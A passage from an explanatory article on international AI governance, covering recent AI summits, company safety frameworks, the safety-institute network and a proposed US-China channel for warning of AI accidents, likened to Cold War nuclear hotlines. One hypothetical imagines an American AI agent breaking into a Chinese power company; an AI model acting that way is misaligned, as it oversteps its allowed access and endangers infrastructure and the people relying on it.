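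The later summits gave safety less attention. China and about 60 others signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Getting US support meant limiting the text to voluntary commitments that required very little of any country.

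None of the declarations binds a government, and the summits have done more to align companies' practices than states' laws. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul resemble those that California now requires by law. Developers in stricter jurisdictions therefore have to keep at least part of the promise, while elsewhere they can drop it, as Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

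They also encouraged governments to set up safety institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network of them in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes compare methods for testing models and have run joint exercises, which could let one country rely on another's results and spare developers duplicate tests. But the network gives its members no new legal powers, so Britain's institute still needs developers' consent to test their models.

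### Why warnings may come before limits

Sharing warnings about accidents is easier than agreeing on limits because warnings help both sides even if they continue to race. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, an early call can help engineers stop it and reassure Beijing that Washington did not order an attack. The American government does not have to trust China or reveal all its data centres to make that call.

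The same happened with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could lead to war, and in 1972 the same negotiations produced the first limits on their long-range missiles. But between the hotline and those limits, the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled.

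An AI channel could be a step towards limits. Triolo thinks it would require domestic reporting duties, and if both governments adopted these to make the channel work, their rules would become more alike without a treaty on regulation. The two governments would also build up a shared record of accidents, which would give them some basis for deciding which kinds of development were too dangerous.

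The channel could also make limits seem less urgent, because leaders could truthfully say they had made each accident less harmful even as the total damage grew. Suppose there are ten incidents a year, and early warnings reduce the damage from each one from 100 to 60, so the total falls from 1,000 to 600. If faster development then doubles the number of incidents, the total rises to 1,200, even though the channel works as intended.

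Warnings also would not give a government the early notice of a rival's progress that pacing often requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An incident channel is for reporting failures, so a laboratory that made rapid progress without an accident would have nothing to report. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has suggested that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If he is right, the channel will probably remain a substitute for limits, at least until relations improve or an accident frightens both governments.
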